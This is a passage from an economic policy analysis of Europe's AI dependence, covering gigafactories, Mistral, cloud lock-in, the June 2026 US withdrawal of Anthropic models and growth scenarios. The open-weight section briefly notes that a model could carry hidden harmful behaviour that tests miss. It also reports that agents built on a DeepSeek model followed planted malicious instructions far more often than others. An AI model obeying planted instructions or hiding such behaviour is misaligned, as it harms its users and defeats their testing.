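Waiting for a grid connection can cost far more. If the data centre above is finished but has no power for a year, its owner loses €650 million, about as much as the higher electricity price would cost over 15 years. Owners can limit the loss by ordering chips later, but they still lose a year of sales. The think tank Ember estimated in 2025 that new data centres in Europe's main hubs, including Frankfurt, Amsterdam and Dublin, waited seven to ten years on average for a connection. In Ireland, where data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, the grid operator had largely stopped accepting new data centres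 around Dublin.

Public opposition is a smaller problem so far. Dupont and Pollack-Joyce report that Europeans who would welcome a data centre nearby outnumber those who would oppose one by 31 percentage points, compared with 2 points in the United States. They expect this could change if data centres start using much more power.

Expensive electricity mostly affects where companies build data centres, not who can use AI. Data can travel from Munich to a computer in Virginia and back in about a tenth of a second, and the customer pays the same price wherever the computer is. European users therefore lose little directly, but the region loses construction work, tax revenue and some control over the computers its firms rely on.

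### The delayed gigafactories

The EU's main response is a plan for up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres for training and running AI. The European Commission expects each to cost at least €4–5 billion. According to Agence Europe, each must have at least 25,000 advanced AI processors in the first phase, as many as Europe's most powerful public AI facility has now. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) puts the full requirement at three to four times that number, which would be 75,000 to 100,000.

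| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Companies submit 76 informal proposals from 16 countries; the formal call is due by the end of the year |
| 30 July 2026 | The formal call opens, with a deadline of 12 November |
| October 2026 | The deadline moves to 3 December |
| 5 November 2026 | The deadline for the first lot, of up to four projects, moves again to 4 February 2027 |
| Mid-2028 | Target for starting operations, set before the last two delays |

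The 2025 proposals, reported in Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*, suggested strong interest in building gigafactories. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) attributed the October delay to a lack of bids. The lack of bids is weak evidence that interest had vanished, because the deadline was still three weeks away and companies often submit such bids at the last moment. Stan reports that the November delay gave national governments more time to commit money. A manager at České Radiokomunikace, a Czech company preparing a bid, complained in Sedlák's *Sliby vs. realita* that another unexpected delay looked unprofessional. The company is already building a large data centre near Prague, which it could expand into a gigafactory.

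Of the €30 billion planned for AI gigafactories, the EU hopes to attract €20 billion from companies. The other €10 billion would be public money, half from the EU and half from national governments. But according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU has committed only €1 billion of its €5 billion so far. The remaining €4 billion depends on the EU budget after 2027.

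Companies finance the construction of a gigafactory themselves, and the EU and national governments promise to buy computing time once it opens. The EU's purchases can equal at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and national governments must at least match them. For a gigafactory with €3 billion of equipment, the EU could promise up to €510 million. The operator must find other customers for most of the capacity.

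Some of the gigafactories' customers will probably be American. The rules allow Amazon, Microsoft or Google to rent a large part of a gigafactory, and the conditions meant to keep it under European control may not apply to the services they run there. Open Future sees a contradiction, since the EU wants the gigafactories to reduce its dependence on those companies. Most of the chips will also be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

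Even if the EU builds all seven gigafactories, they will not close the gap in compute with the United States. The full €30 billion is about a twentieth of what a few American technology companies were forecast to invest in 2026 alone. The gigafactories are more useful for running AI under European law than for overtaking American developers.

### How far Mistral is from the frontier

The French developer Mistral works with far fewer chips than its American rivals. It trained Mistral Large 3, its largest model of 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia chips. The American company xAI had put 100,000 similar chips into a single data centre more than a year earlier.

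The difference in quality was smaller than the difference in chips. When Mistral released the model in December 2025, it ranked sixth on LMArena among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. LMArena is a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. The best open-weight models were themselves behind the leading closed ones, so Mistral was probably several months to a year or more behind the frontier. It has stayed this close partly because researchers publish many of their methods.

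Reaching the frontier would take much more money. Keynes cites a figure of about €800 billion over three years for building a leading model in the EU, and suggests that the goal is unrealistic. Each year's spending would equal roughly 1.5% of the EU's GDP and more than 150 times what Mistral raised in 2025. The total must include a lot of infrastructure, because training one model costs far less.

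Mistral can still be valuable without leading the field, because many of its customers need a model that is good enough and under their control. It lets them run its models on their own servers, which suits banks, hospitals and governments with sensitive data. Its customers include the French armed forces.

### The case for buying AI

Training a model is expensive, but the developer can spread the cost across customers worldwide, so each pays only a small part of it. If an employee who costs €50,000 a year saves 2% of working time with a chatbot, the firm gains up to €1,000. A subscription at €20 a month costs €240 a year, so up to €760 of the gain stays in Europe. Denmark has no frontier developer, yet its firms have the highest rate of AI use in the EU.

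Lane makes the same argument for whole economies: if American technology raises productivity abroad, Europe could have high incomes with little investment at home.

Cheaper American products could also raise real wages in Europe by improving its terms of trade. Suppose euro area residents spend 2% of their income on American digital products, and AI makes those products 20% cheaper. Their real income rises by

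0.02 × 0.20 = 0.4%

even if no European firm becomes more productive. But if the euro area earns 1% of its income by selling similar products abroad and has to match the price cut, it loses 0.2%, half of the gain.

The economist Paul Samuelson showed in 2004 that a country can lose more than it gains when a trading partner becomes better at making the goods that country exports. This risk may be greater in Europe's trade with China than in its trade with the United States, because Chinese products increasingly compete with European machinery and cars. Europe's benefit from American AI also depends on whether suppliers pass on their gains through lower prices.

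### Following the payments through Ireland

Euro area payments for intellectual property located in the United States rose fivefold in a decade, or about 17% a year. This increase is a poor measure of Europe's growing spending on American AI, because most of it came before companies bought much generative AI and the payments also cover older software, drug patents and brands.

Multinational companies' tax arrangements distort the figure further. Many American technology companies sell to Europe through subsidiaries in Ireland, where corporate tax is low. If a French firm pays one of these subsidiaries €100 for software, France records an import from Ireland, but the payment doesn't appear in the euro area's trade with the rest of the world, because both countries use the euro. Whether the euro area records any import from outside depends on who owns the software.

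| Where the €100 goes | US parent owns the software | Irish subsidiary owns the software |
|---|---|---|
| Wages, other costs and tax in Ireland | €20 | €20 |
| Licence fee to the United States | €70 | €0 |
| Profit belonging to the American parent | €10 | €80 |

In both cases €80 goes to the American company, and the euro area's current account worsens by €80. Only the licence fee counts as a payment for US-located intellectual property, so the recorded figure is €70 in one case and zero in the other. (Tax would differ a little in practice.)

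Until about 2020, several American companies sent licence fees from Ireland to subsidiaries in tax havens such as Bermuda. Ireland then closed that route, and a 2017 American tax reform had already made it more attractive to keep intellectual property in the United States. Google began licensing its technology from the United States in 2020, so fees that had gone to Bermuda were added to payments to the United States, even if European customers spent no more than before.

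Irish subsidiaries also sell to customers in Britain, the Middle East and Africa, and pay American licence fees on those sales too. Ireland pays more than €100 billion a year for intellectual property, or over €18,000 per resident, which is too much to be explained by what people in Ireland use. The fivefold rise therefore reflects the growth of American technology companies and changes in where they hold their intellectual property, and is a poor measure of what Europeans pay for AI.

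In the ECB's 2026 survey, 52% of workers used AI, which would be nearly 90 million people across the euro area. If they all paid €20 a month for a chatbot subscription, the total would be roughly €21 billion a year, just over 0.1% of euro area GDP. Many use free versions, so the actual cost is lower. Companies also pay for cloud computing and for AI agents, which suppliers often price by the amount of work done, and these costs could grow much larger. Still, Bergeaud's central estimate is that AI will raise euro area productivity by 2.9% over ten years, so payments abroad could multiply several times before they used up most of the gain.

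Some of the profits also return to Europe, because Europeans own shares in American technology companies. Those dividends and capital gains go mainly to wealthier households and pension funds, not to the workers and firms that lose work to AI.

### Can suppliers raise their prices?

The market for AI models has been competitive so far. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Customers who always want the newest model have saved much less.

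Cloud computing is a bigger concern. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European market in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group, and European providers had about 15%. Moving to another provider is expensive, which gives the current one room to raise prices. For example, a firm might pay €1 million a year, the same price a rival charges, and need to spend €600,000 to move. Over a three-year contract, moving would cost €200,000 a year, so the current provider could raise its price by up to 20% before the firm had a financial reason to leave.

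The EU's Data Act reduces this problem by banning fees for switching cloud providers from 12 January 2027, but it can't remove the cost of rewriting software or retraining staff. Firms can protect themselves by building systems that work with more than one model. This costs more at first but makes it believable when they threaten to leave a supplier.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the company behind Claude, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't quickly block only foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the government lifted the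 controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

The immediate damage to European customers was probably small. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) notes that Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only that week and allowed very few customers to use Mythos 5. Hardly any European firm could have come to depend on either. The order named only these two models, so customers could go back to older Claude models or switch to other companies' models. They lost access to the new models for about 19 days.

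Europeans were in a worse legal position than Americans, even though both lost access. The order barred foreign nationals wherever they were, so it covered almost every European user, including a German engineer in Ohio, but not an American in Munich. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that American customers lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners in time.

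Nationality checks could make another US order more harmful. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). With such checks, developers could cut off foreigners while continuing to serve Americans, and the US government would then face less pressure at home to restore access.

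The order also came without warning. Anthropic said it arrived on a Friday afternoon and did not specify the security concerns behind it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, wrote in Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026) that Europe was becoming "a digital colony between two AI empires". One short interruption doesn't justify that description, since European firms still had a choice of suppliers. But it showed that the US government is able and willing to cut European customers off from a model within hours.

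Whether Europe should pay for its own frontier model as insurance depends on how likely a long interruption is and how much damage it would do:

expected yearly loss = yearly chance of an interruption × its length in years × share of output lost

If there is a 2% chance each year of a six-month interruption that cuts output by 5% while it lasts, the expected loss is 0.05% of GDP, or about €9 billion a year for the EU. That is far less than the €267 billion a year implied by the figure Keynes mentions. With a 10% chance and a 30% cut in output, the expected loss rises to 1.5% of GDP, about as much as the model would cost. European firms don't yet depend on AI enough to lose 30% of output, but they could come much closer to that level of dependence as agents take over more work.

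### Open-weight models as a fallback

Keeping open-weight models ready is a cheaper form of insurance. Once a firm has downloaded one, neither the developer nor a foreign government can switch it off. Many of the best come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and they are some months behind the leading American models. If the lag is six months, a firm that lost access to American models in December would have to use models roughly as good as those available in June. That would be a nuisance for most office work, but it could be a serious handicap in fields such as cybersecurity, where attackers may have newer models.

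Running a large model takes more than an ordinary office computer. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. Each takes up about one byte, so the model needs at least 671 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight advanced Nvidia chips can provide this but costs several hundred thousand euros, so small firms would have to rent space on a shared one.

Europe might not have enough of these servers if everyone needed them at once. If euro area workers spend 1.5% of their working time using AI, about 2.5 million are using it at any moment of the working day. At 200 people per server, they would need about 12,750 servers with about 102,000 chips, or four gigafactories of the minimum size. AI agents would need many more. This possible shortage is a better argument for the gigafactories than the hope of catching up with American developers, because the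 capacity would be useful even if no European company built a leading model.

Chinese models carry their own risks. DeepSeek's app, which Italy's privacy authority blocked in January 2025, sends users' data to China. A firm that runs a Chinese model on its own servers doesn't send its data there, but the model may still avoid topics that the Chinese government censors, and a developer could hide harmful behaviour in it that tests miss. An American government institute reported in September 2025 that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The institute has an interest in making American models look good, but buyers can repeat such tests themselves.

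Many Europeans are also reluctant to use Chinese models. Dupont and Pollack-Joyce cite polling in three EU countries in which 33% of respondents were uncomfortable with Chinese models and 9% were comfortable. For American models, 22% were uncomfortable and 17% were comfortable. In a separate poll across 24 countries, 47% supported building a European AI even if it worked less well, and 31% did not.

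Chinese companies could also stop releasing the weights of their best models. Alibaba kept its largest model of 2025, Qwen3-Max, closed while releasing the weights of smaller ones. Firms could keep using the versions they had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind newer models. Mistral's open-weight models would then matter more, because they give Europe a supplier that the United States and China would find harder to cut off.

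These models all still run mostly on American-designed chips. In January 2025 the US government announced limits on AI chip exports that would have applied to 17 of the 27 EU countries, including Poland and Austria, but it withdrew them in May before they took effect. A ban on chip exports would hurt Europe more slowly than losing access to a model, because installed chips keep working for years. Europe could threaten to withhold ASML's machines, which manufacturers use to make the chips American companies design, but ASML relies on American components.

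A fallback is useful only if firms have prepared it. A bank that uses an American model to answer customers would need an alternative already installed, tested on its own enquiries and connected to its account systems. Without that work, it could need months to put a replacement into service, even if it could download one in a day.

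## Scenarios in which Europe's economic position weakens

Europe's economic position could weaken if it uses AI too little, pays too much for it, loses access to it, misses the growth that comes from faster research, or suffers in a crash of AI shares. These are scenarios rather than forecasts, and several could happen together. A policy that guards against one may do nothing about another. In *AI preparedness*, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describes five paths that AI itself might take, from a plateau to a takeoff in which AI systems automate their own improvement, and warns governments against betting heavily on any one of them.

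### Europe uses AI less than its rivals

In one scenario, American, Chinese and European firms can all buy the same AI, but European firms take longer to reorganise their work around it. Their rivals cut costs first, take customers from European firms and invest the extra profit. If the European economy then grows, for illustration, half a percentage point a year more slowly than the American one, its output falls by about 5% relative to American output in ten years. The ECB's scenarios imply that slower adoption alone would lower Europe's growth by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year, which would reduce its output by 1% to 2% over the decade.

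The cost of delay is higher in two published models. In their Encompass article, Dupont and Pollack-Joyce estimate that AI would be worth €1.2 trillion a year to the EU by 2030 with fast adoption and €0.7 trillion with slow adoption. The difference is a little under 3% of the EU's present GDP. They built the model themselves and do not say in the article who paid for it.

They put the benefit so far at €0.2 trillion a year, or about 1% of GDP, within the range that workers' reports of saved time imply. But even on their slow path, it rises to nearly 4% of GDP by 2030. Bergeaud expects less than that from ten years of AI, so their slow path is rather optimistic.

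Implement Consulting Group's *The economic opportunity of AI in the EU* estimates the gain from generative AI at 8% of GDP after ten years of widespread adoption, but at only 2% if adoption comes five years late. Google, which sells AI, commissioned the study, as it acknowledges in *AI can boost growth and make Europe more competitive*.

The loss looks so large partly because the comparison stops in year ten. At that point, a region that started five years late is where an early one was in year five, before most of the benefit had arrived. By year fifteen it could have the same 8% that the early region had in year ten. Delay does lasting damage only if early users keep an advantage, for example because they have taken customers who don't come back. Yıldırım (2026), in *AI and Trade*, sees a risk that differences in growth will compound in this way, and finds that most EU economies trail the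 leaders in adoption.

The time people spend using AI at work would be a better early warning than the number of firms that have tried it. Another sign would be American banks, law firms and consultancies raising their output per hour faster than European ones. Lane thinks a similar gap may open with China, which is promoting AI throughout its economy, but without comparable surveys, Europeans might first notice it in the price and quality of Chinese exports.

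However, Europe may not be slow to adopt AI. Dupont and Pollack-Joyce report that the median EU country ranks 27th for ChatGPT messages per person and the United States ranks 51st. In data from Anthropic, AI use in EU countries resembles that in the middle of America, and only California, New York and Washington, DC, are far ahead. Like Microsoft's estimates, these figures make it hard to argue that Europeans are reluctant to use AI, but they include private use. The data on working hours, in which Americans are well ahead, are more relevant to productivity.

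### The income goes to suppliers abroad

Europe could use AI as heavily as the United States and still fall behind, because American companies supply most of it. If changing AI supplier became as expensive as changing cloud provider, these companies could raise their prices and take a large part of what European customers saved by using AI.

Assume that AI saves both economies 3% of GDP, that American suppliers keep 40% of the European saving, and that the euro area's economy is 57% of the size of the American one. The gains are then

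Euro area: 3.0% × 0.60 = 1.8%

United States: 3.0% + (3.0% × 0.40 × 0.57) = 3.7%

Europe's relative income falls by about 1.8% (1.018/1.037 = 0.982), even though both economies use AI equally well.

If more of the gains from AI went abroad, GDP figures might show only part of the loss. A licence fee paid abroad is an import and lowers European GDP, but the profit of an American-owned subsidiary in Dublin counts towards European GDP. National income leaves out such profits, so it would then grow more slowly than GDP. A change in pricing would be an earlier sign, such as suppliers demanding a share of each customer's savings instead of a fixed fee per user.

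AI abroad also affects Europe through ordinary trade, making imports cheaper but increasing competition for European producers. Yıldırım concludes that Europe "cannot free-ride its way to growth" and needs both open trade and its own use of AI.

So far, customers have kept most of the gain because suppliers compete with one another. In the example, American suppliers collect 1.2% of euro area GDP, more than ten times the cost of subscriptions for every worker who now uses AI. They could charge that much only if rival models, including free ones, stopped being good substitutes.

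### The best models stay in America

American companies could also stop selling their best models to Europeans. The US government could order this, as it briefly did in June 2026, or a company could decide that it would earn more by using a model itself than by selling access to it. For instance, a developer whose model was unusually good at designing drugs might keep the model and sell the drugs. European drugmakers would then face a competitor with better tools than they could buy.

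A one-year delay in getting equivalent models would leave Europe's output about 0.3% lower if AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, and 3% lower if it adds 3 points. RAND's *Is Europe ready for the rise of AGI* puts European models 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, which suggests how long the delay could be if Europe had to rely on its own models. The delay and the resulting loss might also grow, since a developer could use its best model to build the next one while everyone else worked with older tools.

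*The Global Impact of AI* (2025), an IMF working paper by Cerutti and colleagues, models a country's gain from AI as depending on its mix of industries, how well prepared it is, and its access to data and technology. It finds that AI could raise growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Europe is in the group that gains more, but mostly because the model assumes it has good access to data and technology.

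Europeans would probably see warning signs before any lasting loss of access to American AI. American developers might release models in the United States months before Europe, check users' nationality, or start businesses in their customers' industries.

AI developers have a strong reason not to withdraw from Europe, because they need paying customers to finance their data centres and Europe is one of their largest markets. A company that withdrew would hand those customers to its competitors. This incentive protects Europe from one company's decision, but not from a US order that covers all the developers.

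### AI speeds up research itself

Europe could lose most if AI speeds up research, including research on AI. Better models would lead to better training methods and chip designs, which would produce still better models. The AI systems doing this research would run on computers, so the places with the most computing power could run the most of them. The United States could run about 15 times as many as the EU, based on rough estimates of computing power for 2025.

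In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report from the research institute RAND Europe, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) study what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would mean for Europe. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. In their summary, published by the Centre for Future Generations, they say AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They argue that without preparation, the EU may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and being marginalised.

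As an illustration, suppose the American economy grows by 4% a year and the European one by 1%. After ten years Europe has lost

1 − (1.01/1.04)^10 = 25%

of its relative output, although its economy is 10% larger than at the start. The United States has not averaged 4% growth over a whole decade since the 1960s.

The example also assumes that Europe gets nothing from America's faster growth, but new medicines, materials, software and published ideas cross borders. If half of the extra growth reached Europe, its economy would grow by 2.5% a year. After ten years, it would be 28% larger, although it would have shrunk by about 14% relative to the American economy. Most Europeans would surely prefer that to both economies growing by 1% a year.

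AI already helps to build AI. In 2025 Google reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests algorithms, had cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. In autumn 2026 Google DeepMind released four Gemini models in seven weeks, and its chief executive credited better AI for the faster releases. That is a much bigger claim than a 1% saving, but the frequency of releases is imperfect evidence of the speed of research, because a company can also release smaller improvements more often.

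Even very fast progress in the laboratory may take a long time to change the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are limits to how fast people and institutions can change, so AI's economic effects will take decades. Lane also expects the long-run impact to take decades, but he cites a calculation by Asirvathan, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) that newer technologies have spread faster than older ones. AI also runs on computers that firms already own.

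Doubts about rapid growth from AI are most convincing for physical industries, where new products still need testing and factories. Software and AI research face fewer such obstacles, and the United States leads in both. Growth could therefore be concentrated in those fields for years before factories anywhere benefited.

American productivity growth above 3% for several years running would be a clear sign of this scenario. Patents might give an earlier sign. Lane's figures already show a much higher rate of AI patenting in the United States than in the euro area, although patent counts don't measure what the inventions are worth.

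### AI share prices collapse

AI companies' share prices reflect expectations of large future profits. If those profits don't arrive, the shares fall, shareholders spend less, and technology companies cancel data centres. European makers of chip machinery and electrical equipment then lose orders.

Many Europeans own shares in large technology companies without having picked them. In late 2025 American companies made up more than 70% of the MSCI World index, which many savings funds follow, and eight large technology companies made up about a quarter. A saver with €10,000 in such a fund had about €2,500 in those eight. If their shares fell by 60%, the saver would lose about €1,500, even if every other share kept its value.

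Europe's total holdings are harder to measure. US Treasury surveys show several trillion dollars of American shares of all kinds held in the euro area, but much of this belongs to funds in Ireland and Luxembourg that also have customers elsewhere.

Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the IMF, estimated in *The Economist* in October 2025 what a crash on the scale of the dotcom collapse would cost. American households would lose more than $20 trillion, about 70% of US GDP, and foreign investors more than $15 trillion, about 20% of the rest of the world's GDP. Suppose people spend three cents less for each dollar they lose. Demand then falls by

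United States: 70% × 0.03 = 2.1% of GDP

Rest of the world: 20% × 0.03 = 0.6% of GDP

If Europe matched the average for the rest of the world, the gap between European and American output would narrow by about 1.5%, but only because Americans had become poorer faster than Europeans. This would not help Europeans who had lost jobs or savings.

It is doubtful that a fall in share prices would narrow America's lead over Europe. Between March 2000 and March 2003, Germany's DAX index fell by about 73%, compared with 49% for America's S&P 500, although the dot-com boom had been mainly American. American productivity kept growing quickly after the crash because firms went on using the computers they had bought. A fall in share prices now would leave the models and data centres in place, so it could cut Europe's wealth without reducing America's lead in using AI.

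Possible early signs include falling rental prices for AI chips, heavier borrowing by data-centre owners and postponed orders at ASML. All three can also have harmless causes. For example, chip rents fall whenever a better chip appears.

### Taxes, pensions and defence

European governments would lose tax revenue if Europe missed growth it could have had, but not merely because the United States grew faster. If an economy of €18 trillion, about the size of the EU's, grows by 1.0% a year instead of 1.5%, after ten years it is €1 trillion smaller than it would have been. With taxes at 40% of GDP, close to the EU average, governments then collect €400 billion a year less, which is more than the €343 billion that EU countries spent on defence in 2024. The net loss would be smaller, because faster growth would also have raised public-sector pay.

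Tax revenue could fall even if Europe adopted AI quickly, because taxes on labour, including social contributions, bring in about half of the EU's total. If a firm replaces an employee who costs €50,000 a year with an AI service that costs €20,000, the government loses €19,000 at a labour tax rate of 38%. It gets back €7,500 if it taxes the firm's extra €30,000 of profit at 25%. The remaining €11,500 is lost unless the employee finds another job.

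Most state pensions in Europe come out of current workers' contributions, so slow growth makes them harder to pay. Suppose pensions cost 12% of GDP, the number of pensioners rises by 15% in ten years, and each pension rises only with prices. Pensions then cost 12.5% of GDP if the economy grows by 1.0% a year, and 11.9% if it grows by 1.5%. Growth helps less in countries such as Germany, where pensions normally rise with wages. The Netherlands relies more on pension funds that invest around the world, which makes its pensioners less dependent on Dutch growth but more exposed to a crash in American shares.

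Relative size matters most in defence, because how much a country needs to spend depends on what its rivals can afford. Most EU countries belong to NATO, whose members agreed in 2025 to spend 3.5% of GDP on core defence by 2035. If Europe's output fell by 5% relative to a rival's, Europe would have to spend 3.7% of GDP to keep the same military balance, or 4.7% if its output fell by 25%. Faster growth in the United States would make an ally richer rather than a rival, but Europe would have less say in the alliance, and its armed forces might depend on American AI.

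### The strategy, the Dublin meeting and the envoy's plan

The EU's main policy against slow AI adoption is the Apply AI strategy of October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission launches two strategies to speed up AI uptake in European industry* (2025) says the strategy is meant to speed up the use of AI in key industries and the public sector. The Commission said it would mobilise about €1 billion, or roughly €30 for each of the EU's more than 30 million businesses. That money can pay for advice and demonstration projects, but not for the reorganisation that most firms need.

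On 13 November 2026 the EU's national leaders met in Dublin for their first discussion devoted to AI. A note prepared for them listed computing, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models as things Europe buys from abroad (EconoTimes, *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe's AI Capacity in Dublin*, 2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said Europe would need at least €500 billion for its wider technological independence (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, 2026). In their account of the meeting, the leaders did not say how governments and private investors would share the cost.

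A dispute between member states over competitiveness spending in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034 had already delayed the gigafactories, according to Stanciuc's *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (2026). Five days after the Dublin summit, a group including the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the economist Philippe Aghion called for that budget to reserve money for AI, according to Euronews' *Europe cannot 'sleep through the AI revolution'* (2026).

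The most detailed plan comes from Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI. He had planned to report in March 2027, but AI was advancing so fast that he presented a first set of recommendations on 30 November 2026. He says Europe has 12 to 18 months to build momentum if it wants to be among the leaders in industrial AI (B.T., *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet*, 2026).

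The plan covers health, transport, manufacturing, farming and food, defence and space, and robotics. It also proposes European AI models, a European chip design house, and a rise in the EU's share of the world's AI computing power from under 5% to 15% by 2030. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) reports that each of the plan's ten initiatives has steps for the next 12 months, and that Snabe wants simpler rules, more data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted financing. None of these proposals is binding. The Commission is collecting comments until 22 January 2027, according to The News International's *EU unveils 'industrial AI blueprint' to lead global race* (2026).

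The 12-to-18-month window is a judgement, and Europe could still catch up after it closes. Firms can adopt AI later, though they may lose customers in the meantime. The window closes between late 2027 and mid-2028, which is enough time to change testing rules or train staff, but the plan's first gigafactories will open in mid-2028 at the earliest.

To meet the target of tripling its share of the world's computing power, Europe would have to more than triple its own, because the world total is growing too. If the world total grows eightfold by 2030, Europe's computing power must grow 24-fold.

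Snabe also chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which sells industrial software and automation. A plan centred on industrial AI would suit the company well, though that doesn't make his advice wrong. The European Commission found no conflict of interest, and he suspended his roles at Google Cloud and the AI company C3.ai for the length of his mandate, according to its announcement, *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*.

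The proposals address different scenarios.

| Proposal | Scenario it addresses | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Apply AI strategy | Slow adoption | Little money for each firm |
| Envoy's programmes for six sectors | Slow adoption | Not binding, and firms must do most of the work |
| 15% of world computing power | Restricted models; faster research | Very expensive, and mostly on American-designed chips |
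| European AI models | Restricted models; income going abroad | They may stay behind the frontier |
| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which the Commission proposed in November 2026 | Income going abroad | Governments may pick weak companies |
| A more integrated single market | Slow adoption; income going abroad | National governments have resisted it for decades |
| An AGI preparedness report, proposed by Negele and colleagues | Faster research; restricted models | A report alone changes nothing |

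The IMF's *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* (2025) argues that Europe needs a more dynamic single market to keep pace with the United States. None of the proposals protects Europe from a crash in AI shares, and building more data centres would add to the losses if demand for AI fell short.

### Whether to use AI or build it

Several people behind these plans think Europe should spend on using AI and let others compete to build the best model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU's AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI* that Snabe told the EU's commissioners this at a private seminar on 4 September 2026. A Commission expert gave similar advice, with examples such as easier testing rules for self-driving cars and a digital adviser for farmers. Von der Leyen said in her annual address to the European Parliament that Europe can get the most value from AI without building frontier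 models.

If American models stay available, helping firms adopt AI would bring a faster return than building gigafactories. The €10 billion of public money planned for gigafactories could instead give two million small firms €5,000 each for training and for cleaning up their data. A firm with ten employees who each produce €80,000 a year would earn that back in under eight months if its productivity rose by 1%. The true return would be lower because some firms would have spent the money anyway, but no plausible European model would pay off so quickly.

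Aghion and former commissioner Margrethe Vestager called in September for Europe to hold 15% of the world's computing power by 2030, and Snabe's plan now has the same target. Their argument is good if Europe could lose access to American models, because the loss would do more damage if Europe relied heavily on AI. This doesn't mean Europe must match the best American model, because enough computers to run good open-weight models would cover much of the same risk for far less money.

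Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, objects to the Commission's priorities for another reason, saying it has been too slow to enforce the AI Act. He points to recent hacks by AI agents. A serious accident could also slow adoption if firms stopped trusting agents with their systems.

The leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 in Alden Biesen, Belgium. The EU budget they are negotiating begins only in January 2028, after Snabe's 12 months have passed.
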